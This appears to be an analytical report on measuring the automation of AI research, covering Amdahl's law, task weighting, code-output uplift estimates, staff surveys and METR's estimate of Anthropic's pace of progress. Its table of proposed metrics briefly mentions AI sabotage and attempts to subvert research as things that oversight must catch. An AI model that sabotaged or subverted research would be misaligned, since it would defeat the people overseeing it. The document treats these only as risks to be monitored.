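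Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers in 50 percent of cases, and that Mythos Preview did better in 64 percent in April 2026. Sceptics expected research judgment to be among the tasks that stayed human longest, so this improvement is some evidence against a permanent barrier to automating it.

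A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning decisions were, or how bad the mistakes were in the other 36 percent. Choosing a good next step is also easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next year. Epoch AI's tests that autumn still showed weaknesses in experiment design, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Models may be good at choosing between options people have set out and much worse at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. In that case, AI could take over many individual decisions while people continued to supervise the projects.

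### How the experts divided

The ladder and the expanding pie come from a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong opinions formed two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important tasks. Steve Newman and Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued over AI 2027 earlier that year, both co-wrote the workshop report. Participants still broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

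Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. When AI takes over more tasks, the fast camp sees a larger share of research speeding up. The slow camp argues that AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid automation only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner. When AI fails at something, the slow camp sees a bottleneck, while the fast camp often sees a problem with the software around the model and expects a burst of progress once someone fixes it.

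Early measurements would not easily show whether the human share will keep shrinking, either. Suppose people do 50 percent of research at the start, of which AI will never be able to do 5 percentage points, and the other 45 halve every six months. After a year the automated share would be 84 percent, compared with 88 percent if the whole human share were halving. Few laboratories could measure their automated share precisely enough to tell the difference. After three years, the limit on the overall speedup would be about 18-fold in the first case and 128-fold in the second.

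Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from one level of the ladder to the next, and whether researchers whose old tasks AI has taken over keep finding new ones that it can't do. The second measure would help show whether the work left to humans is really shrinking or is being replenished by new tasks, which a laboratory would miss if it counted only its original ones.

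## How dividing and weighting tasks changes the automated share

The share of research that appears to be left to humans depends partly on how a laboratory counts automation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists three figures that Anthropic published about its own research in August 2026. Its model Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, led 26 percent of it, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. All three come from the same ratings, so Anthropic could truthfully report its automated share as 0, 26 or over 90 percent. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 1, 1.35 or more than 10.

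The rating scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) and runs from 0, for no use of AI, to 5, for AI that needs little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The levels don't measure how many hours people still spend on a task, which we need to apply Amdahl's law. For example, a level 4 task might take a person one minute to approve or a whole morning to correct.

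### Stages and steps

Suppose a project has ten stages of ten steps, and each step takes a person an hour. AI learns to do nine steps in every stage instantly, and people still do the tenth. A laboratory that counts fully automated stages would report that 0 percent of the project is automated, because every stage still needs a person. If it counted steps, it would report 90 percent. If it counted a stage as automated once AI did most of it, it would report 100 percent.

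The project now takes 10 hours instead of 100 whether the laboratory counts steps or stages, so the speedup is at most tenfold. Amdahl's formula gives this answer for both, as long as the automated share and the task speedup describe the same units. For steps, the automated share is 0.9 and the task speedup is unlimited. For stages, AI helps with all ten, but each goes only ten times faster because it still contains an hour of human work. Combining the share of stages with the speedup of steps wrongly predicts either no speedup or an infinite one.

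How finely to divide work into tasks is therefore a choice, and METR (2026) notes in a paper on task substitution that economics has no standard way to do it. Epoch AI found the US government's occupational database, O\*NET, far too coarse for AI research. One O\*NET task for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could cover almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch made its own list of more than sixty tasks, splitting a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. That rule would split every stage in the example above.

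Epoch also divided work more finely where it requires research taste, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do that work. In a simple count of tasks, this gives such work more entries and makes the automated share look smaller. The choice is sensible for tracking progress, but someone who wanted a higher share could split up coding instead.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* divides the work differently to produce a public index of how much AI research AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and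 a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The company weights the categories by the hours they used to take. Counting each of the 378 categories once instead could produce a different share from the same ratings.

### Scattered human work

The tenfold limit assumes that people start their part the moment AI finishes. Suppose they start an hour later instead. If people do one step in each of the ten stages, the delay occurs ten times and the project takes 20 hours, so the limit falls to 5. If people do one whole stage and AI does the other nine, the delay occurs once and the project takes 11 hours, so the limit is 9.1. With a four-hour delay, the limits are 2 and 7.1. The automated share by step is 90 percent in both arrangements.

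Such waits seem to be common. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. A session that never had to wait could finish in a fifth of the time. But a researcher can supervise several sessions at once, so the waiting delays each project much more than it reduces the laboratory's total output.

Scattered human steps also require more checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that all have to succeed. AI can do several neighbouring steps in a chain, and a person checks only the final result. The model assumes this check takes the same effort however long the chain is. In the ten-stage project, scattered human steps split the AI's work into ten chains, which need ten checks. If the human work is a single stage at the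 end, the other 90 steps form one chain and need only one check.

Errors accumulate over a long chain, though. At 99 percent reliability per step, AI completes nine steps without a mistake 91 percent of the time, but 90 steps only 40 percent of the time. A laboratory would probably add some checks to the long chain at points it chose, whereas it couldn't choose where scattered human steps interrupt the work.

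In the model, a company may give AI a step that people do better, because keeping it human would break a chain of AI steps and require another check. The automated share can therefore jump even if AI hasn't improved at the step it takes over. Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in data on ordinary occupations and business processes. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. Where the steps suited to AI were more spread out, AI did fewer of them, even when their share of the workflow was the same. A language model had to supply the order of the tasks for most occupations, but the results also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

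An average over the whole laboratory does not show where the human work is. Suppose a laboratory has four equally large lines of research. If AI does a quarter of the work in each, each can go at most 1.33 times as fast. If AI does all the work in one line and none in the others, human work does not limit that line's speed. The laboratory's automated share is 25 percent in both cases. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task, since an average could conceal a nearly closed loop of AI improving AI.

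### Which weights Amdahl's law requires

Tasks also differ in length. Suppose a project takes people 360 hours, with 90 tasks of one hour each and ten tasks of 27 hours each. If AI takes over the 90 short tasks, it does 90 percent of the tasks, but those tasks made up only 25 percent of the time. People still need 270 hours for the other ten, so the project can go at most 1.33 times faster. Using the 90 percent figure in Amdahl's law would give a limit of ten times faster.

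The table applies other weights to the same project. It assumes that AI takes six minutes, costs $20 and writes 200 lines of code for each of its tasks, and that people cost $100 an hour and write 100 lines for each of theirs. The last column shows the speedup limit that Amdahl's formula would give for each share.

| Weight | Automated share | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 90% | 10 |
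| Human time before automation | 25% | 1.33 |
| Current working time, human and AI | 3% | 1.03 |
| Lines of code | 95% | 19 |
| Current spending | 6% | 1.07 |

Only weighting tasks by the human time they took before automation gives the right limit on the speedup, because Amdahl's formula compares the old and new times for the same work. The elasticity formula needs the same weights.

Lines of code barely measure work that involves no code, such as deciding what to test. The statistic that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merges is a share of this kind of output. A share of spending understates automation whenever AI is cheaper than the people it replaces. If the price of the AI in the example halved, its share of spending would fall from 6 to 3 percent, even though it did the same work.

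Value would be the most useful weight if anyone could divide it among tasks. When a result needs both a good question and working code, removing either leaves nothing, so all of the value could be attributed to either one. Shares of value make sense only to the extent that one kind of work can replace the other.

AI's share of current working time falls as AI gets faster and rises as a company runs more agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. This would make AI's share 85 percent, but people might have needed far more or far less than 5.7 days to do the same work. One large project can also greatly raise the ratio. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which used about 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year.

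In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculates how much the estimated gain in output can depend on whether tasks are weighted by the time they took before AI or the time they take now. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster, those tasks take up 10 percent of a person's time, and no task can replace another. If the 10 percent was measured before AI, output rises by 8.7 percent. If it was measured after, the tasks must have taken up 36 percent of the person's time before AI, and output rises by 40 percent. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 instead, the share is the same before and after AI, so the gain is 17.5 percent either way.

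### New tasks that AI made cheap

A laboratory that measures tasks by the time people would have needed can still overestimate its speedup if the list of tasks changes. Suppose that AI does 90 of 100 one-hour tasks and people do ten. Because the automated tasks now take so little time, the laboratory soon has AI do 900 of them, while people still do the same ten. The automated share of current work is then 900 of 910 hours, or about 99 percent, and Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 91 times. But the original project still needs ten human hours, so it can go no more than ten times faster.

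One commenter on a Redwood Research post objected to the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does. METR's paper distinguishes three kinds of uplift, which differ when the work changes. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do what they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, and it normally lies between the other two.

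In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents that take an hour each and code changes that take five. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. Because of how the engineer values the two tasks, half the day goes to each with or without AI, so the engineer still produces four documents a day but now produces four code changes instead of 0.8. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3. The value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.24.

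The automated share explains the difference. Code changes took up 50 percent of the old day, so Amdahl's formula gives an overall speedup of 1.67 when they go five times faster. If people did the new mix of work at the old speeds, code changes would take up 83 percent of their time, and the formula would give 3. A company that surveys its current tasks and estimates how long people would have needed for them therefore measures the uplift on new tasks, which is normally the largest of the three.

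The overstatement has no upper limit when people take up tasks they would never have done by hand. METR calls these Cadillac tasks, because AI's effect is like cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota without making every car cheaper. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes how one of the two economists began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each might previously have taken months, but he had written almost no such software, which suggests that it was worth little compared with the effort.

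Cunningham gives another example from his own work. If he spends five minutes a day on AI literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours by hand, he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. He thinks his real gain is much smaller, because he would otherwise have spent little time on such reviews.

That argument shows only that a task was worth less than the time it used to take. If Cunningham chooses well, a daily review is worth at least five minutes of his other work and less than eight hours, so the gain could be anywhere between almost nothing and a doubling. In AI research, an extra check that nobody had time for might save a week of training on faulty data, while many extra charts would change no decision. METR also warns that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, or use it partly to learn, which can reverse its ranking of the three uplifts.

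Coarse task categories can hide the same change. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly use Claude for around 11 percent of tasks in O\*NET, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80 percent. But a translator may use Claude for short, routine passages and translate difficult texts by hand, and O\*NET counts both as one task. Applying the 80 percent reduction to the whole task then exaggerates the gain.

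One way to keep the baseline fixed is to define tasks by their purpose. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tilling soil by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor as three procedures for one task. An AI laboratory could likewise list "find out whether this result is real" as one task, whether people reread the code or AI repeats the experiment a hundred times. If the laboratory lists procedures instead, a task can look hard to automate when it is about to disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which may be unnecessary if AI systems can share information in other ways.

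### Time spent and time needed

Amdahl's limit depends on the shortest time in which people could do the work that has to stay human. Even a perfectly accurate time-use study measures only how long people spend on their work now. If researchers hold an hour-long meeting to choose the next experiment, the study records an hour, even if they could have decided in fifteen minutes.

Counting work that people do only out of habit as work that needs a human can make the estimated limit on the speedup too low. If people still spend 10 of the original 100 hours, but 4 of those only out of habit, the laboratory could cut the human work to 6 hours, which would raise the limit from 10 times to 16.7 times.

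Work done only out of habit can also inflate the automated share. Suppose 40 of the 90 automated hours went to reports that nobody read. Without any AI, the laboratory could have dropped the reports and finished in 60 hours. If AI does the rest of the automated work instantly, those 60 hours fall to 10, so AI accounts for a sixfold speedup at most. The rest of the tenfold gain comes from eliminating the unread reports, which the laboratory could have done without AI.

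A laboratory could get closer to the true minimum by comparing teams that produce similar results and finding which use the least human time. Economists have compared hospitals and bank branches this way since the 1970s. Even the team that uses the least time may use more than the work requires, especially if all the teams have copied the same routines.

### What the proposed metrics would reveal

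Because no single share is enough, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics to be read together. Some track automation or the pace of progress, and others track whether people can still oversee the work.

| Metric | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Which tasks AI might be able to take over |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result |
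| Staged sabotage attempts | How often oversight catches them |
| Misalignment tests | How much oversight the models need |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast efficiency is improving |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers feel faster, and by how much |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as starting a training run |
| Researchers' time allocation | Which activities still fill people's days |
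| Defects in AI output | Whether review is keeping up |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Headcount and performance of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people, and whether AI widens the gaps between them |
| Computing power by use | How much goes to AI working inside the company |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to computing |
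| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Where company rules no longer require a person |

Tracking how researchers spend their time comes closest to measuring the work that humans still do. Software would sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. If reviewing rose from 5 to 40 percent of the working week, a company would know that it had become a main bottleneck. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and a change in company priorities could shift the figures even if no work had been automated.

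The shares of time researchers spend on each task also have to add up to 100 percent of the working week, however much AI does. Researchers who hand over 90 percent of their old work fill the freed time with other tasks. To see the work left to humans shrink, a company would also have to record how many human hours a comparable project takes each year.

With time shares from before and after AI, a company could also estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Cunningham's model, people divide their time so as to produce the most, and

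σ = 1 + ln(R₁/R₀) / ln(s)

where R₀ and R₁ are the time people spend on the work that AI speeds up, divided by the time they spend on everything else, before and after AI. If coding becomes ten times faster and falls from 50 to 30 percent of researchers' time, σ is about 0.63. If it stays at 50 percent, σ is 1. Cunningham cautions against assuming a constant σ when the time savings are large, so the estimate may not hold for much faster AI.

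Capital's share of spending is the fraction of all research spending, including salaries, that goes to computing power for research. It should rise as AI replaces people, but it also rises for other reasons. A company that spends $80 million on computing power and $20 million on staff has a capital share of 80 percent. If it doubles its spending on computing power to train larger models, the share rises to 89 percent without any new automation. Jones and Tonetti cite earlier work by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu in which automation raises capital's share while better machines lower it. The two effects can cancel out, so automation can continue while the share stays steady.

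A breakdown of computing power by use would help separate these causes. If the company's internal AI agents use a growing amount of computing power relative to the models that serve customers, automation is a more likely explanation than general growth. Headcount is harder to interpret. It could fall because AI does more of the research, but Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might hire more people to do the work AI can't.

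Most of these metrics record automation only after it has happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that they have no threshold for excessive automation, which matters for any rule that would trigger a pause.

Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last bottleneck could greatly speed up research but hardly change the metrics. If AI takes over nine of the tasks in the project with ten 27-hour tasks, the share by count rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the limit on the speedup rises from 1.33 to 13.3. Automating the last task adds one more percentage point and removes the limit.

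The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance tracks the results of research directly, so it avoids the problem of counting tasks. If a model needs half as much computing power this year to reach last year's score, efficiency has doubled, whoever did the work. But this metric doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from AI, and the improvement can also come from larger training runs or better data.

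## What code output and staff surveys imply

AI can do a large part of a company's work without making its researchers much faster. In a 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that employees used its model Claude in 60 percent of their work and felt 50 percent more productive. If that 60 percent were the automated share, under Amdahl's law they could work up to 2.5 times as fast, well above the 1.5 times they reported. To estimate labor uplift, we also need to know how much more people get done.

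Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports both the share of code written by AI and the amount of code merged per engineer. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high. In one place the post gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include a year when output was already rising.

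The two figures are slightly inconsistent. If people wrote the other 20 percent, they would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as before AI, while also directing Claude. Claude's real share is probably higher. Anthropic says its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other tools. The company also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

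### From eight times the code to a labor uplift

In July 2026, Kwa calculated how large a labor uplift the eightfold rise implies. The simplest version assumes that coding used to fill half of research time, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI speeds up nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, people keep spending half their time on coding. Code output rises eightfold, other work stays the same, and each counts with an exponent of one half:

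U = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83

The result depends heavily on what share of time coding used to take. If it was a third, the uplift would be 2, and if it was 60 percent, about 3.5. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable, and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary the share.

The value of σ matters much less. The elasticity formula gives the uplift for any σ, but it needs the coding speedup, s, which Anthropic has not published. Kwa gets around this by using the increase in code output, M, which depends on both how fast people code and how much time they spend on it. In the model,

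M = s^σ · U^(1−σ)

When M is 8, only one coding speedup and one uplift fit each value of σ.

| σ | Coding speedup required | Time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, so people move most of their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the old coding time, they must code 23 times as fast. The freed hours let them do 1.7 times as much other work. At σ = 3, code easily replaces other work, so people nearly double their coding time and need to code only about four times as fast. The uplift is similar in both cases because the larger coding speedup at σ = 0.5 is roughly offset by the lower value of extra code.

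The close agreement is partly luck. Near σ = 1, Kwa shows that a change in σ changes the uplift by

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) · [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)

where β is the share of time that coding used to take. The square bracket is zero when M is about 7.4. At M = 8, raising σ by 1 raises the uplift by only about 2 percent. If code output had risen 20-fold, the uplift would be 4.5 at σ = 1 but 3.4 at σ = 0.5. Code output will therefore become a less precise guide to uplift if it keeps growing, and Kwa estimates that it had passed ten times the old level by the end of June 2026.

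### Why fixed proportions do not fit

At σ = 0, every advance needs the same mix of coding and other work, as Amdahl's law assumes. If coding took half of researchers' time and then stopped taking any, they could do twice as much of the other work and use twice as much code. Any more code would be useless, so code output could only double. An eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had filled at least 87.5 percent of research time.

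Kwa also uses the table to find a lower limit on σ. It seems reasonable to Kwa that Anthropic's staff code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding, which would put σ above about 0.5. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time. If they still spent half of it coding, σ would be close to 1.

The limit conflicts with the study of GitHub developers, which found a pattern consistent with an elasticity of 0.25. At that value, Anthropic's staff would have to code about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much useful code. But the two elasticities measure slightly different things, and extra code may help research more than it helps app releases.

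But σ could be low at Anthropic too if much of the new code does little for research. Kwa rules this out by assuming that people divide their time in the way that helps research most. Someone more confident that code cannot replace other work could conclude instead that people don't divide their time this way.

### What the extra code is worth

AI probably speeds up some code much more than other code. A script that draws a chart is low-stakes, but the code for a large training run is high-stakes because an error can waste weeks of computing. In a more detailed model, Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of coding time, the eightfold rise implies that people write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for a labor uplift of 2.5. The uplift ranges from 2.3 to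 2.7 as the low-stakes share of coding time varies from 90 to 30 percent. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is also about 2.5.

AI may also use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 randomized trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the tasks where METR allowed AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise in code, adjusted for the extra lines. With that figure, the more detailed model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

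Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code explains more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordiness could explain the later growth only if newer models were much wordier than older ones, and according to anecdotal reports they are not. If wordiness did account for a factor of two, the eightfold output would amount to four times as much real code, which gives an uplift of exactly 2 in the simplest version of the model.

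Some of the new code does work that would not have justified an engineer's time before. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes may well have been useful, but the company had put them off for a long time, so they were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's other work.

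Kwa sets a minimum value for such code. Most people write it less than 25 times as fast with AI as they would by hand. If they choose their work sensibly, it must therefore be worth at least 4 percent as much as the code they would otherwise write by hand, or they would write that instead. This is a weak guarantee, because if half of the new code were worth only that much, the uplift in the simplest model would fall from 2.8 to 2.0.

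People may also write code for reasons other than its value to research, such as enjoying it. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. But the average covers everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, whatever their job, so some of the increase may come from people outside research. Kwa thinks a change in who counts as a contributor is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

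Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks these doubts could together defeat the argument. In a comment that Kwa quotes, Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that about half of the code has very little value. Real output would then have risen only about 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. He also takes the question of who is included in the average more seriously than Kwa does.

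Rush's assumptions are not extreme. In the simplest model, an uplift below 2 only requires the real increase in code to be less than half the reported increase, although Kwa writes that it would require very large effects from wordiness, low-value code or poor choices.

The argument for a higher uplift is that AI helps with more than code. If it also made the other half of research 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and Rush's version from 1.6 to 1.8. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions gives only mixed support for this. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time at 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who follows AI advice would gain at some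 moments and lose at others, without knowing in advance which they are.

### A fourfold uplift and less than doubled progress

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate than Kwa's. In March 2026, the company polled 130 employees on its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In the model's system card, the safety report released with it, Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold figure seriously but estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. Kwa quotes another passage, in which Anthropic describes the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling and attributes it more to carrying out engineering work than to research judgment.

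The two figures can both be true because they measure different things. Researchers who work faster still need compute for experiments, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs, however fast researchers work. The table holds experiment compute fixed and applies Greenblatt's rule of thumb for combining labor and compute to three estimates of the labor uplift.

| Estimate of labor uplift | Research speedup | Pace of capability progress | Smallest automated share under Amdahl's law |
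|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt, April 2026) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35% |
| 2.5 (Kwa, July 2026) | 1.7 | 1.4 | 60% |
| 4 (Anthropic staff, March 2026) | 2.1 | 1.8 | 75% |

A true fourfold uplift would therefore make progress less than twice as fast, but not far less. For Anthropic's lower figure to be right, either labor must matter less than Greenblatt assumes or the real uplift must have been less than fourfold. Anthropic seems to believe the first, since it estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, which implies that a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

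Greenblatt believes the second. In the Redwood Research post, he called a true fourfold labor uplift very unlikely and thought that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he became convinced that the uplift was fourfold, he would expect fully automated coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years.

Anthropic's checks also suggest that staff overestimated the model's contributions at first. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

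### Developers who felt faster than they were

The best-known reason to distrust such reports is METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly decided for each task whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The slowdown is out of date, since it came from much weaker models and partly from inexperience with them, but the roughly 40-point error in the developers' estimates is still relevant because people won't necessarily get better at judging their own speed as AI improves.

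METR (2026) repeated the experiment with AI from late 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than the data suggest. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help a lot. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer measured how much work it took.

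METR then turned to surveys, despite their weaknesses. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed and the same ratio held for them, their fourfold figure would mean they produced 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value, a range that includes Kwa's estimate. This correction is rough, because the workers in METR's survey had different jobs and the March poll tried to exclude projects that people took on only because of AI.

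The answers about value may be too high as well. Answers to two of METR's questions should have been roughly equal but were not. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial, which could have made them more accurate or merely more cautious.

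### METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to decide whether its models could replace researchers, which is a different question from how much they help. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that, for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

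The wording may also have encouraged low answers. In the survey, Anthropic told employees that their responses were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in one table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

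METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based this on outside evidence, such as its own tests. In Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not question them further this time, though it wrote that it expected the numbers to fall if it did.

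These faults would make a model look less capable, whereas the trial suggests that people overstate how much AI speeds them up. A single discount for overconfidence therefore cannot correct both kinds of survey. METR recommended letting employees give any percentage, surveying more of them and using neutral wording. For productivity surveys, it recommended asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the employees who do the work.

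More broadly, METR criticised Anthropic for treating the lack of full automation as enough to rule out the danger. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, people might still choose the direction of the research. Every employee could then truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher, even if progress had already become much faster.

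## Measured progress where AI writes most of the code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and Google put AI's share of its production code at more than 75 percent in October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Google reported no significant acceleration.

The two shares of code give no reason to expect such a difference. Suppose coding used to take up half the research hours at each company, and AI now does its share of the coding instantly. Amdahl's law then gives a labor uplift of 1.67 at Anthropic and 1.6 at Google. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute, models at both companies would improve about 1.2 times as fast as before.

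### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen staff and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

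The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the 1.9 figure compares the recent rate with the average over the 19 months before October 2025.

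The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgment to most of the staff who worked on it, so some may have disagreed.

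Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks this also ruled out a reading that the public models alone allowed, in which progress jumped once, at Mythos, and continued at the old rate before and after it.

A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. If a company's score used to rise by one point a month, it would be eight points higher after four months with either a single four-point jump or a doubling of the rate. After eight months, it would be 12 points higher with the jump and 16 with the doubled rate. Outsiders who have to wait for releases will see the difference later than the company does.

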